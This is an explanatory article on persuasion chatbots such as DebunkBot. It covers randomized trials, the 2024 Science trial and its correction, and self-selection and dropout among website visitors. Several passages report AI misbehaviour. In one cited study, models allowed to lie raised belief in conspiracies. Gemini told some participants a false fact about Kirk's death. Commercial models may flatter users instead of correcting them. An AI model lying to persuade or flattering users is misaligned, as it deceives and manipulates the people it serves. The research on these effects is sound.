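# Persuasion chatbots opened to the public, and the people who choose to use them

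## What a persuasion chatbot is, and what changes when it is opened to the public

A persuasion chatbot is a program instructed to shift a person's belief in a set direction through a written conversation. The aim is usually to bring the belief closer to the evidence. The person names a conspiracy theory, or a doubtful claim about medicine or the climate, and the chatbot argues against it. A large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, writes each reply during the conversation. The chatbot can therefore respond to the reasons the person gives, which someone writing a leaflet or a fact-check article would have to guess in advance.

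Researchers first tested these chatbots on paid participants in experiments, then put some of the chatbots on public websites. The main case is DebunkBot, which Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand built for a trial on conspiracy beliefs. Its public website drew tens of thousands of visitors after press coverage in September 2024. *Human-AI dialogue research*, the same three researchers' list of their team's studies, also links to a public chatbot on climate change and to one for parents worried about the HPV vaccine, which protects against a cancer-causing virus.

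### A conversation with an aim

In an invented example, a user thinks that NASA staged the moon landings. She types in the theory and then her reason for it, which is that the flag ripples in the films although the Moon has no wind. The program condenses this into one sentence, that NASA faked the landings, and asks how confident she is that it is true. She answers 70 out of 100. The chatbot then grants that a moving flag looks odd without air, and explains that a rod along the top edge held the cloth out and that the cloth swung when the astronauts twisted the pole into the ground. She writes back that NASA could have filmed all that in a studio. The chatbot replies that the Soviet Union, which had strong reason to expose a fraud, accepted that Americans had walked on the Moon. After one more round, she rates the same sentence at 50.

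Her belief about the landings is the focal belief, the one the chatbot argues against. The exchange is a debunking dialogue, a short conversation in which the chatbot answers the user's own reasons for a false belief.

*Debunkbot Analysis* (Dollman, 2025), a study of data from the public site, reproduces DebunkBot's system message, the text a developer places before a conversation, which the user does not see. The model's instructions are to "very effectively persuade users to stop believing" the theory in question and to use language an average person can follow. The program inserts the theory and the user's rating into that text and sends the user's written reasons as the first message, so the chatbot's opening reply already addresses them.

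A persuasion chatbot's instructions determine which side it argues. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), researchers asked people to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then randomly assigned the chatbot to argue for or against it. Even well-meant instructions can lead to arguments that don't fit the user's view. In a branch of the DebunkBot site for people who disagree with experts, Dollman told the chatbot that ketogenic diets might have health benefits beyond cutting calories, and gave the idea a 55% chance of being true. The chatbot argued as though Dollman were certain of a ludicrous claim.

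General assistants such as ChatGPT or Claude may also persuade people without being asked to. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, 2026) gives that name to the logical appeals, framing and encouragement that appear when someone only wants information or advice. But a general assistant has no particular belief that it is meant to lead the user to. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, tells its models to avoid "steering users with an agenda" and to default to objectivity, though it lets developers and users override most of its guidelines. So the same model can be a general assistant in one place and a persuasion chatbot in another. DebunkBot, for example, started on an OpenAI model and now runs on Google's Gemini, according to Bittel's *DebunkBot Uses AI to Make Belief In Conspiracy Theories Crumble*.

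A persuasion chatbot will reliably argue against the user's belief, while a general assistant may not. Someone who believes the moon landing was faked may well get a sound correction from a general assistant. But Rand told The Wall Street Journal that commercial models are also meant to produce answers the user likes, and that it is unclear how much they will correct people rather than flatter them.

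### How researchers test one

The basic measure is the belief rating, the number that the invented user gave twice. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) used a scale from 0 ("definitely false") through 50 ("uncertain") to 100 ("definitely true"). Participants rated the model's one-sentence summary of their theory before the conversation, then rated the same sentence afterward. The rating is a self-report, so its accuracy depends on how carefully and honestly the person answers.

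The invented user's answer fell by 20 points, but the chatbot may not have caused the whole drop. Writing out her reasons may have already given her second thoughts. She may have wanted to be polite, or moved the slider carelessly. People who give an extreme first answer also tend to give a milder one the second time, even if nothing has happened in between. A before-and-after difference combines all of these effects with any effect of the chatbot.

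To isolate the chatbot's effect, researchers use a computer to randomly assign each participant to the debunking dialogue or to something else. If the groups are large enough, they will be similar at the start in both measured and unmeasured traits. A clear difference between their average ratings at the end can then be attributed to what each group received.

The comparison group often has a control dialogue, a conversation with the same AI on an unrelated topic. Costello and colleagues had their comparison group talk about the American medical system, whether cats or dogs are better, or past experiences with firefighters. Like the treatment group, these participants described a conspiracy theory, chatted with an AI for several rounds and gave two ratings, but the AI did not try to debunk the theory.

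In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) studied conspiracy theories about the July 2024 attempt to kill Donald Trump and the September 2025 killing of the activist Charlie Kirk. They randomly assigned people to a debunking dialogue, an irrelevant dialogue, or a static list of the facts then known. Comparing the debunking dialogue with the irrelevant one gives the effect of the conversation and the facts together, while comparing it with the list gives an idea of what the conversation adds to the facts.

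The people in these trials are a paid sample. A survey company recruits them and pays them to take part, and they usually don't know the topic when they sign up. For the 2024 trial the researchers used CloudResearch, which keeps a pool of such participants, and filled quotas so that the group matched the United States census on age, gender, race and ethnicity. They screened out people who could not write a coherent answer or who failed attention checks. They also left out of the analysis anyone who named no real conspiracy theory or who rated their belief in it below 50, so the remaining participants at least leaned towards belief. The researchers list the use of volunteers among the trial's limitations, but these people volunteered for survey work rather than for an argument about a conspiracy theory.

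### What changes on release

People choose whether to use a chatbot on an open website. In American University's *AI DebunkBot Effectively Persuades People from Believing Conspiracy Theories*, Costello said that the site was secondary to the research paper, that the team made it so people could try the bot for themselves, and that its traffic came from news stories. There were no quotas, so anyone who read about an AI that talks people out of conspiracy theories could try it. A seeker is a person who uses the chatbot by choice, without pay or assignment. Self-selection is the process by which people sort themselves into users and non-users, and it leaves the two groups different. Some of the differences, such as age or party, are easy to ask about. Questionnaires mostly fail to capture others, such as curiosity, a taste for argument or a doubt that had already begun.

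Seekers also know what the bot is for. Researchers told participants in the 2024 trial that they would be talking with an AI. Visitors to DebunkBot can also infer its purpose from its name, and its landing page invited them to test their beliefs and asked, "Will you change your mind?" Dollman finds this framing slightly antagonistic because it suggests that visitors who keep their beliefs have won. The framing could make some people more resistant to changing their minds. It could also deter those same people from using the bot, which would leave a more open-minded group of users. The wording alone isn't enough to show which happens more.

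A paid participant who quits halfway will usually lose the payment, whereas a visitor to a free website loses nothing by closing the tab. Visitors who leave because they find the first reply tedious or insulting never give the second belief rating, which comes at the end. They may be the people whose beliefs the chatbot changed least, in which case an average over those who stayed would overstate the chatbot's effect. Experimenters can let people stop talking without losing the measurement. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, a button let participants end the chat after their second message, and the survey then took them straight to the second rating. A public site can add the same button, but it has little way to make visitors answer the questions that follow.

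Finally, a public site usually has no comparison group. Every DebunkBot visitor who goes through with the conversation gets an argument against the belief they entered, and Dollman notes that the site's data come from neither a random sample nor random assignment. If visitors' ratings fall, the data can't show how far they would have fallen anyway. A website could in principle give half of its visitors a control dialogue, but this would be awkward, because someone who came to argue about the moon landing has good reason to leave if they get a chat about cats and dogs.

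### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Whether a persuasion chatbot works can mean at least three things: whether it changes the beliefs of people whom researchers assign to it, whether it changes the beliefs of people who seek it out, and whether the people it was built for, those who hold the false belief, seek it out at all. A randomized trial with a paid sample is designed to answer the first question.

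The gap between the assigned and the seeking audience is an old problem in research on persuasion. Leeper (2016), in *How does treatment self-selection affect inferences about political communication?*, goes back to the psychologist Carl Hovland, who observed in 1959 that an experiment's audience is "fully exposed to the communication", while the audience outside consists of those who expose themselves to it. A trial's average therefore blends two groups. If *s* is the share of participants who would have used the chatbot of their own accord, then

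average effect = *s* × (effect among seekers) + (1 − *s*) × (effect among everyone else).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a trial finds an average drop of 10 points beyond the control group's, and that one participant in ten would have sought the chatbot out. Those seekers might have dropped by 28 points and everyone else by 8, or the seekers by 1 point and everyone else by 11. The trial's average would be 10 either way, but on an open website, where the users are seekers, the chatbot would work very well in the first case and hardly at all in the second.

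The two effects may be equal, in which case, as Leeper says, the average applies to both groups. Leeper thought this unlikely for political messages, because people tend to pick messages that agree with them and to find those messages stronger. A debunking chatbot doesn't fit that pattern well, because anyone who believes the theory can expect the chatbot to disagree with them. A believer who picks it is doing something slightly unusual, and it is hard to predict by reasoning alone whether such a person will be easier or harder to persuade than the average participant.

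Data from people who sought out a chatbot don't show how those who didn't would have responded to it. *Self-selection of Information and Belief Update* (2025), an experiment on COVID-19 vaccine information, describes a similar problem. When people take in only information that already interests them, researchers can't observe how they would have responded to other information, and the interest itself may affect how much they change their minds.

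An effect size cannot tell us whether believers will choose to use a public chatbot at all. Costello and colleagues conceded in 2024 that it was "quite unlikely that all, or even many, entrenched believers" would choose to talk with one. Roland Imhoff, a psychologist at the University of Mainz, raised the same doubt in DW's *AI can debunk conspiracy theories. Can it help your uncle?* (2024). His main concern was that the trial informs us about believers who are willing both to join a social science study and to face a chatbot that contradicts them. *When Audiences Can Tune Out* (Srinivasan, 2025), a paper on political advertising, considers both who is likely to opt in and how well the message works on those people. The good that a public chatbot does depends on both, because even a strong effect on the people who seek it out changes few false beliefs if hardly any of them hold one.

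Many people who seek out a persuasion chatbot may not want their minds changed, or may not even hold the belief it would argue against. The DW journalist who tried DebunkBot posed as a moon-landing doubter and entered a rating of 70 for a theory the journalist did not believe, so any drop in that rating would have been part of the act. In Tech & Learning's *DebunkBot*, a teacher of writing and journalism tried it out for possible use in class. Bittel reports that Costello recommends it for finding one's own blind spots, which comes close to wanting correction, but also for moments when someone else is talking nonsense and an outside mediator would help. In The Wall Street Journal, Rand advised anyone who knows a believer to pull up the site on a phone and try to get that person to talk to it on the spot. In that case, the person whose belief is under discussion did not seek out the chatbot.

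## What the randomized trials with paid participants found

The most careful measurements of a debunking chatbot's effects come from people who did not seek one out. The 2024 trial that led to the DebunkBot site is the natural benchmark for public users. The researchers have since corrected its data and run several more trials, including two on conspiracy theories that were only days old. The standard debunking dialogue lowered belief in every trial, by between about 7 and 17 points on the 100-point scale. How public users compare therefore depends partly on which trial is used as the benchmark.

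### The 2024 trial

Costello and colleagues published two experiments in 2024 with nearly the same procedure. Participants in the first experiment began by rating 15 well-known conspiracy theories and then did an unrelated task. Next they described in their own words a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence or experiences that had convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, condensed this into one statement for them to rate. A computer then assigned 60% of them to a debunking dialogue, also with GPT-4 Turbo, and the rest to a control dialogue. The conversations ran for three rounds and took 8.4 minutes on average. Afterward, participants rated their statements again, and then the 15 theories.

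A rather high share of these participants named a theory they believed, and the researchers suspected that the list of 15 had influenced their answers. For the second experiment, they dropped the list. Instead of asking outright which theories people believed, they explained what a conspiracy theory is and asked whether any seemed compelling. They also disabled copying and pasting to make it harder for participants to have another AI write their answers.

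Across the two experiments, the debunking dialogue lowered belief in the participant's own theory by about 20% of the starting rating. A drop of that size would take a person from 80 to 64, still well above the "uncertain" mark. Most participants still believed their theory afterward, as Science News pointed out in *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone's belief in conspiracy theories*. Belief in the 15 listed theories also fell, by about 3 points in the original analysis, although the chatbot had mostly not discussed them.

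The researchers contacted participants from the first experiment again after 10 days and after two months. Average belief in the focal theory had barely changed since the end of the conversation. About 14% of participants did not complete the follow-up, but even if all of them had returned to their original ratings, the two groups would still have differed by nearly 13 points. The lasting change also makes politeness a poor explanation, because participants might adjust their answers to please a chatbot they have just talked to, but they have little reason to do so two months later.

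### The correction

In June 2026, *Science* issued an expression of concern about the trial, which it had published. Journals use these notices to warn readers of a possible problem while they look into it. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* describes two faults that the researchers found after learning that some published values were hard to reproduce. The screening rules in the article did not match those in the published analysis code, and an error in merging code had added stray rows to the public dataset. The researchers sent *Science* a corrected analysis and reported that its results matched the originals in direction, statistical significance and substantive size.

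On 29 September 2026, Costello, Pennycook and Rand posted the corrected files in *Data from* (2024), the article's public data archive. After screening, the first experiment has 748 participants and the second has 1,346. Of these 2,094 people, 2,044 gave both belief ratings, whereas the article had counted 2,190 believers. The average fall in belief is still about 20% and still lasts two months.

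The effect in points hardly changes either. A later reanalysis in *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) found a gap between the debunking and control groups of 17.0 points in the first experiment and 12.8 in the second, compared with 16.8 and 12.3 in the original article. The reanalysis used 753 and 1,302 participants, slightly different numbers from those in the corrected archive, so its estimates may differ slightly from the corrected ones.

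It is unclear whether *Science* has finished its evaluation. Evidence from other teams is especially valuable because the corrected results come from the original researchers. In Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan reported that he and his students at Dartmouth College had reproduced the results in two independent experiments. This is good evidence that the chatbot works when other researchers test it, but it doesn't help much in estimating how well it works, because the article gives no effect sizes for those experiments.

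### Which parts of the conversation matter

*Just the Facts*, from November 2026, reports two new experiments with 2,193 paid participants. In Study 1, Costello and colleagues compared the original debunking dialogue with seven variants, each with one feature changed. Among the 333 people who had the original version, average belief fell 10.9 points, from 80.5 to 69.6. Study 1 had no control dialogue, so this figure includes any change that would have happened without the debunking.

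Unlike Study 1, Study 2 had a control dialogue. Belief fell by 14.6 points after the debunking dialogue and by 1.4 points after the control, so the debunking itself lowered belief by about 13 points. If ratings in Study 1 would also have fallen by about 1.4 points without the debunking, the effect there was between 9 and 10 points. Study 1 used GPT-4 and Study 2 used GPT-5.2, but the larger effect in Study 2 is not clear evidence that newer models debunk better, because the studies also differed in how they recruited people and decided who counted as a believer.

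The researchers kept only people who had rated their belief at 50 or more. People selected for high first ratings tend to give lower second ratings, an effect called regression to the mean, but the small fall in the control group shows that this accounted for very little of the change in belief. People also responded unevenly, which the averages don't show. Of the Study 2 participants who began above 50, 23% ended below it after the debunking dialogue, compared with 1.5% after the control dialogue.

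The persuasive effect depended mostly on evidence. In one variant, the researchers told the model to persuade people without evidence or reasoned argument. It used stories and appeals to feeling, and belief fell by only 3.8 points. Two other changes made no detectable difference. Belief fell by 11.6 points when the researchers told the model to inform rather than persuade, and by 13.8 points when they asked for shorter replies, which cut the AI's side of the conversation from about 1,200 words to about 600.

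People can respond to bad evidence as well as good. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found that models allowed to lie could substantially raise belief in conspiracy theories that participants were unsure about. Telling the models to give only accurate information greatly weakened this effect.

Study 2 also included a group who read one tailored message from the AI and could not reply. Their belief fell by 11.8 points. The researchers estimate that the single message kept 79% of the full dialogue's effect, with a plausible range from 58% to just over 100%. A visitor to a public chatbot who leaves after the first reply may therefore have already read the most persuasive part of the conversation. But someone who leaves because the reply was annoying probably didn't respond to it like a paid participant who read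 it through, so the 79% estimate can't be assumed to apply to them.

### When participants know what the chatbot is for

In the standard procedure, participants read that the conversation is a way "to see how humans and AI can engage around complicated topics" and that the AI is neutral, although its hidden instructions are to change their minds. Someone who opens a site called DebunkBot has a better idea of what to expect. Two variants in Study 1 of *Just the Facts* come closer to that situation.

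In the first of these, 132 participants read just before the chat that "the AI will attempt to persuade you" that the conspiracy theory is not true, and their belief in it fell by 9.1 points. In the other, 131 participants read that they would be debating the AI and that "each of you will try to persuade the other," and their belief fell by 11.9 points. Both results are close to the 10.9-point drop in the original version, and chance could explain the differences.

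The groups were too small to rule out a sizeable difference, though. Costello and colleagues calculate that they had an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 6 points, more than half the effect they were comparing against. Their best estimate is that disclosing the aim left 84% of the effect in place, but the data are compatible with anything from about 50% to 125%. Disclosure probably doesn't eliminate the effect, but it could weaken it enough to matter on a website.

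The warning was also mild. The researchers added it to the participants' usual instructions, which still described the AI as "neutral and non-judgmental". The chatbot had the same instructions as in the original version and did not argue more aggressively in the supposed debate. Participants learned of the aim only after they had signed up, described their theory and rated it. Of the 137 people who began the chat after reading that the AI would try to persuade them, five left without giving a second rating. The experiment therefore tests how knowing the aim affects people who are already taking part, whereas on a public site this knowledge can also affect who takes part.

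### Theories only a few days old

A chatbot has much less material to answer a conspiracy theory about last week's events than one about the moon landing. Costello and colleagues ran their trial on the attempt to kill Donald Trump 3 to 11 days after the shooting, when almost nothing was public about the gunman's motives, and their trial on the killing of Charlie Kirk 6 to 8 days after his death. The study has since appeared in the journal *PNAS*, according to New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories*.

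The analysis covered 472 people with conspiratorial views about the Trump shooting and 1,042 with such views about Kirk's death. Compared with a control dialogue about cats and dogs, the debunking dialogue lowered belief in the participant's own theory by 7.0 points in the Trump trial and 7.5 in the Kirk trial. It also lowered belief by 5.6 and 6.5 points more than a list of 15 fact-checked statements about the event, so the list alone lowered belief by only about a point. A single tailored message had a strong effect in *Just the Facts*, which suggests that the list's main weakness was that it did not address the reader's own reasons, rather than that the reader couldn't reply to it. This is only a reasonable guess, because no trial has yet compared a list, a tailored message and a dialogue on the same theory.

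Limited evidence is one likely reason for the smaller effects. In the Trump trial, the model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, relied less on facts than in conversations about older theories, and more on advice to be cautious while so little was known. The newer Gemini 2.5 Pro had more information to use in the Kirk trial, but in 34 conversations it wrongly told participants that Kirk had not been murdered. The researchers kept these conversations in the analysis, and excluding them did not substantively change the immediate effects.

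The samples also differed in ways that make a direct comparison with the 2024 trial unfair. The researchers included people whose written answers were only possibly conspiratorial. In the Trump trial, this middle group's average agreement that there had been a cover-up was 48.5 out of 100, so many were undecided. Belief across the researchers' measures averaged about 65 in the Trump trial and 63 in the Kirk trial, while participants in *Just the Facts* began at about 81, so there was less belief to reduce in the newer trials. The researchers also counted everyone who quit as unchanged, which slightly lowers the average fall. The 7-point fall here therefore does not mean that the chatbot would reduce belief by only 7 points among firm believers in a new theory.

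Evidence of later benefits is mixed. Two months after the first Trump shooting, another gunman hid on Trump's property and was later charged with attempted assassination. People who had talked with the debunking chatbot had about half the odds of thinking the truth about this second incident would stay hidden from most people. The follow-up to the Kirk trial, which asked about an attack on a church in Michigan, found no such effect. The debunking group scored about 3 points lower on belief in other popular conspiracy theories, but this difference was not statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for who had come back to answer.

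### How recruits became participants

The averages in these trials describe people who passed a long series of filters. Costello and colleagues give the full count for both studies in *Just the Facts*.

| | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Started the survey | 3,988 | 2,082 |
| Failed a test meant to catch bots | 8 | – |
| Used a mobile device | 20 | 483 |
| Missed or failed an attention check | 297 | 24 |
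| Left before the experimental stage | 163 | 136 |
| Went to a pilot of other AI models | 173 | – |
| Expressed no conspiracy belief | 1,828 | 296 |
| Rated their belief below 50 | 96 | 126 |
| Called the AI's summary inaccurate | – | 88 |
| Gave no second rating | 38 | 26 |
| Had already taken part | 75 | – |
| **Analyzed** | **1,290** | **903** |

Apart from the missing second ratings and the duplicates, these exclusions are based on what people did before the chatbot argued with them, so they do little to bias the comparison between groups. But they limit the average result to people who hold a conspiracy theory, lean towards thinking it true and pay attention to instructions, and a public site applies none of these filters.

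The share of people who report a conspiracy belief depends heavily on how researchers ask. Among people who passed the earlier filters, 55% expressed no conspiracy belief in Study 1, but only 20% did in Study 2. The Study 1 question invited people to write that they believed no such theory and assured them that they could continue anyway. In Study 2, the researchers removed that invitation and told the AI that sorted the answers to accept loosely related beliefs, such as sightings of mythical creatures, and to count unclear cases as conspiracy beliefs. Some Study 2 participants would probably have reported no conspiracy belief if they had been asked the Study 1 question.

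The researchers excluded mobile users because the chat did not display reliably in mobile browsers. In Study 2, this removed nearly a quarter of the people who started. Rand has suggested that people bring up DebunkBot on a phone in the middle of an argument, but these experiments did not test that use.

Those who remained were fairly sure of their theories, with an average first rating of about 81. But on average they rated the theories slightly below "moderately important" to their view of the world, at 3.6 and 3.9 on a scale from 0 to 8 where 4 carried that label. The participants were considerably better educated than American adults overall, and less religious. Costello and colleagues found no reliable sign that demographic traits changed the effect, although people who trusted AI more tended to change their beliefs more.

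### Paid volunteers and website visitors

The researchers advertised Study 1 as a 17.5-minute study, so nobody signed up in order to argue about conspiracy theories. The sample would still have been self-selected by topic if many people had left on learning the topic, but few seem to have done so. In Study 1, 163 of the 3,663 people who passed the attention check (about 4%) did not reach the AI. In Study 2, at most 52 of the 1,515 people who had answered the demographic questions (about 3%) left before random assignment. Some of these people may have quit for reasons unrelated to the topic.

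Most participants also stayed once the argument began. In Study 1, 38 of the 1,328 eligible people who started the conversation gave no second rating. But participants were more likely to leave a debunking dialogue than a control dialogue. Study 2 lost 5.1% of participants in the debunking dialogue, compared with 2.4% in the control dialogue and 0.8% among people who read a single message. Technical failures explain some of this, but not all. In the Trump trial, 32 people quit the debunking dialogue, roughly 8% of that group, while 3 quit the control dialogue and nobody quit the list of facts. Unlike website visitors, these people stood to lose a payment by quitting.

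*Just the Facts* checked how much dropout affected the results of Study 2. Even assuming that everyone who quit had not changed their mind, the debunking dialogue lowered belief by 12.5 points more than the control. This check works because few people quit; if half the sample had left, the same assumption would have roughly halved the average fall in belief.

Randomized trials with paid participants still involve self-selection, because people choose to join a survey platform and take a study of a certain length before they are randomized. Believers who distrust universities or see no point in questionnaires may not sign up. Costello and colleagues acknowledge that their samples may not represent the most committed believers. The trials may also miss people who would never answer a survey for money but would want to beat an AI in an argument about 9/11, and include regular survey takers who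 completed three rounds but would never have visited the site.

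## How visitors move through the DebunkBot website, and where they drop out

Only about one in ten visitors to the DebunkBot website reached the end, whereas more than nine in ten people who began a debunking dialogue in the paid trials finished it. The fullest account of what happened on the website is an exploratory blog post that Dollman published in January 2025, using data Costello shared. It covers the site's first four months, and several of its planned sections are still missing.

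### From a news story to the consent page

Much of the traffic came from an article in The New York Times. Costello told American University that the team had expected the article to be about the research paper, but the newspaper "heavily featured the DebunkBot part". Other outlets republished the article, including The Star, which titled it *This chatbot pulls people away from conspiracy theories* (2024). Science News also linked to the chatbot. Many visitors therefore already knew that the chatbot had changed other people's minds when they opened the site.

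The only rewards for finishing are the conversation itself and the personalized feedback promised on the landing page. In the 2024 trial, Costello and colleagues paid people to complete a survey that took 31 minutes on average in the first experiment and 24 to 28 minutes in the second.

Visitors next see a consent paragraph. The site is for adults only, according to Tech & Learning, and warns users not to give identifying details. After consenting, visitors can click a button labelled "Do not use my data", which doesn't stop them from using the chatbot. They then complete a captcha, a test meant to keep out automated programs.

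Paid participants did not have this option. They saw a consent screen explaining that their data, with identifying information removed, might be shared with other researchers and public archives, as Costello and colleagues describe in the trial's corrected archive. They agreed by continuing to the next page. Anyone who objected could only leave, presumably without being paid.

### Naming a theory

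Visitors then fill in two text boxes on separate pages. In one they describe a conspiracy theory they find "particularly credible or compelling", and in the other they explain what led them to it. The wording is almost the same as in the second experiment of the 2024 trial, but Dollman doesn't describe a writing test like the one trial participants had to pass first.

A language model classifies the visitor's two answers as a conspiracy theory or something else. If they don't seem to describe a conspiracy theory, the visitor can select "Continue" to have the conspiracy conversation anyway, or "Try other version" to take a separate route for people who disagree with experts. On that route, visitors describe a belief that most people, possibly including experts, would reject. They give their reasons and discuss the belief with the chatbot.

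Dollman used ChatGPT to sort these beliefs by the group that the visitor disagreed with. Scientists were the most common group, with 77 disagreements, followed by historians with 63. The eight most common groups account for 466 disagreements, so the route produced at least a few hundred entries, although Dollman calls the counts very provisional. *AI reduces conspiracy beliefs even when presented as a human expert* describes a similar experiment, in which 955 participants could name either a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief.

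The 2024 trial also let people without a conspiracy theory finish the survey, but the researchers left them out of the analysis. Anyone who analyzes the website's data has to decide how to handle conversations with such visitors.

### Ratings, conversation and a score

Visitors then rate the model's summary of their theory on a slider that starts at 50, so someone who clicks through without moving it looks undecided in the data. Visitors also rate how important the theory is to their view of the world.

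Unlike the trials, the site accepts ratings below 50, and Dollman does not mention a question about whether the summary is accurate. If the model misstates a visitor's theory, the visitor may rate a sentence they never believed.

Dollman keeps the low ratings in the analysis, arguing that a fall from 40 to 20 halves a person's belief just as a fall from 80 to 40 does. This is reasonable, but it also brings in people who rate their own entry at 0 because they don't believe it, and their ratings cannot fall. Including them will tend to make the average drop smaller than it would be among believers only, the group used in the trials.

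The conversation closely follows the trial's debunking dialogue, and visitors can reply up to three times. Unlike the trial, the site doesn't give anyone a control dialogue. It also works on phones, whereas the paid experiments turned many phone users away.

After the conversation, visitors rate the same sentence again. They can then fill in one page about their age, education, politics and so on, and another with comments on the site. Trial participants answered the demographic questions before the conversation, which let researchers compare those who quit with those who stayed. The site has this information only for people who reached the end and chose to give it, so researchers can't tell from it whether, for example, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to leave halfway.

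Finally, the promised feedback ranks the visitor's change in belief against the changes of other people whose theories were about as plausible and as important to them. In Dollman's example, the visitor is at the 61st percentile, so their belief changed more than that of about 61% of the comparison group. The ranking can't influence the second rating on a first visit, because it comes afterward, but it could influence the ratings of visitors who return with another theory, since they know there is a score.

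Current visitors may go through somewhat different steps from those Dollman described. The site has since switched to Gemini, and Rand said in July 2025 that the team was redesigning it to make it friendlier.

### How many came and how many finished

Dollman reports more than 30,000 visitors between September 2024 and early January 2025, with at least 10,000 a week at the peak. The post gives no total for visitors who finished the dialogue and gave a second rating. But when Dollman removes everyone who didn't finish, the scale of the weekly chart shrinks about tenfold. This suggests roughly a tenth finished, or about 3,000 people. The estimate is rough because the chart's scale depends on the busiest weeks, and the completion rate may have differed in quieter ones.

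The team's own visitor counts are higher than Dollman's. Costello said in the American University interview, "I think 65,000 people have tried it so far." That interview was published on 15 October 2024, almost three months before Dollman's figure. In July 2025, Rand said in the Pioneers of AI podcast episode *Can AI talk us out of conspiracy theories?* that more than 100,000 people had visited, with essentially no promotion. The total has probably grown since then, as the bot was still in the news in February 2026, when Bittel reported that the 2024 paper had won a major prize.

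A running total can't fall from 65,000 to 30,000, so Costello and Dollman were probably counting different things. Costello's number may include everyone who opened the landing page, while Dollman's may include only people who started the survey. Costello may also have been guessing. If 65,000 people opened the page, the 3,000 who finished would be less than 5% of them. The number of separate people could be smaller than any of these counts because some visitors come back, like the Tech & Learning reviewer, who put several theories to the chatbot over more than one session.

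It matters where the other nine-tenths left. Someone who closes the landing page has seen none of the chatbot's arguments, so their leaving is not evidence about whether those arguments work. Someone who leaves after the first reply may have been persuaded or put off by it. Dollman plotted how many people remained at each step, but notes that a malfunction made the chart's percentages wrong.

Dollman used ChatGPT to label the theories that visitors entered. The ten most common, from 9/11 with 2,910 mentions to climate change with 591, total 15,339 mentions. If each entry was counted only once, about half of the 30,000 visitors wrote down a theory, and around four in five of those left before the second rating. That would not fit well with Dollman's remark that the vast majority of visitors "just came to check out the site", since someone who writes out a theory has done more than look around.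 But an entry could mention several theories, in which case fewer people wrote one.

Paid participants were much less likely than website visitors to leave early. Costello and colleagues originally counted 342 people who quit before the conversation, or 8% of the 4,162 who opened the 2024 surveys. Payment probably explains much of the difference, and so does the way people arrived. The paid participants had set aside time for a study, while many website visitors had followed a link out of curiosity.

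### Visitors who withhold their data

Dollman reports that 34% of respondents clicked the button to withhold their data, and elsewhere in the post that about a third of the people who finished had done so. If these are separate measurements, people who withheld their data were about as likely to finish as everyone else. They could also be the same figure, in which case the completion rate of those who withheld is unknown. Either way, about 3,000 completers would leave roughly 2,000 conversations that researchers can use, or about 7% of the 30,000 visitors.

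Dollman's main worry is that the people suspicious enough to withhold their data are the ones researchers would most like to study. In the 2024 trial, Costello and colleagues found larger effects among people with more trust in AI and in institutions. So if distrustful visitors withhold their data more often, the remaining conversations will make the chatbot look more persuasive than it was.

The distortion may be modest, because distrustful participants in the trial changed their minds too. The estimated drop in belief was typically about 10 points among people with minimal trust in AI, compared with 12 to 17 points for the two full samples. If belief fell by 10 points among the third of completers who withheld their data and by 15 among the rest, the true average drop would be about 13 points, while the average in the available data would be 15. The gap would be larger if the most distrustful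 visitors to the site were more stubborn than anyone in the trial.

Nobody has measured whether visitors who withhold their data are more distrustful. They could also routinely refuse data collection, or never have held the belief they entered. Bittel reports that teachers have used DebunkBot in lessons on critical thinking, and the Tech & Learning reviewer praised its privacy options as important for use with students. If many of the withheld conversations were classroom exercises, their absence would make the data more useful for studying believers.

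Visitors decide whether to share their data before they describe a theory or read a reply, so on a first visit their decision can't depend on whether the chatbot persuaded them. Withholding can still change which kinds of people appear in the data.

### Entries that are not conspiracy theories

The language model classified 44% of visitors who wrote at least 30 characters as not having described a conspiracy theory. Of these, 67% chose to continue with the conspiracy conversation anyway. Dollman gives only percentages, but they are enough to work out the mix of people in that conversation.

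Out of every 100 visitors who wrote enough, 56 described a conspiracy theory and 44 did not. About 29 of the 44 continued on the same route (0.67 × 44 = 29.5), while the other 15 or so did not. If all 56 who had described a conspiracy theory also went on, the conspiracy route had about 85 people, and the share without a conspiracy theory was

29.5 ÷ (56 + 29.5) = 0.345, or about a third.

The share among completers could be higher or lower, because the two groups may have quit at different rates.

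The paid trial had a much smaller share of unsuitable entries, even though its second experiment asked nearly the same question. By the original count, 514 of that experiment's 2,277 participants (23%) did not give a genuine conspiracy theory. Website visitors may have been more inclined to joke, ask a question or enter an ordinary opinion to see what the bot would do. But the figures also depend on how strictly the model classifies entries, as they did in the team's later experiments.

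These conversations are hard to interpret because the chatbot argues against the visitor's claim even when the claim is reasonable or a matter of taste. A fall in the rating might mean the chatbot talked someone out of a sound belief, while no change might mean the visitor was right to resist. Dollman says that data from people who continued without a conspiracy theory are "not straightforwardly useful" for studying conspiracy beliefs, but does not make clear whether the main results exclude these data.

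### Visitors who leave during the conversation

Dropout is most damaging when visitors leave because of the conversation itself. The average change among those who finish will be too high if annoyed visitors leave, but it can also be too low, because someone convinced by the first reply may see no reason to continue.

In a randomized trial, researchers can calculate how much such dropout could bias the estimated effect. Costello and colleagues did this with a method called Lee bounds in their trials on the Trump shooting and the killing of Charlie Kirk. If 92% of the debunking group and 99% of the control group give a second rating, the researchers remove about 7% of the control group's ratings to make the response rates equal. They remove the highest ratings in one calculation and the lowest in another. The two results give a range for the effect among people who would have answered whichever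 group they were in.

The method assumes that the debunking dialogue affects quitting in only one direction. For example, if it drives some people away, it doesn't also keep others who would have quit the control dialogue. Under that assumption, all 12 differences that the researchers had reported as statistically significant remained different from zero, so this kind of selective quitting could not explain them.

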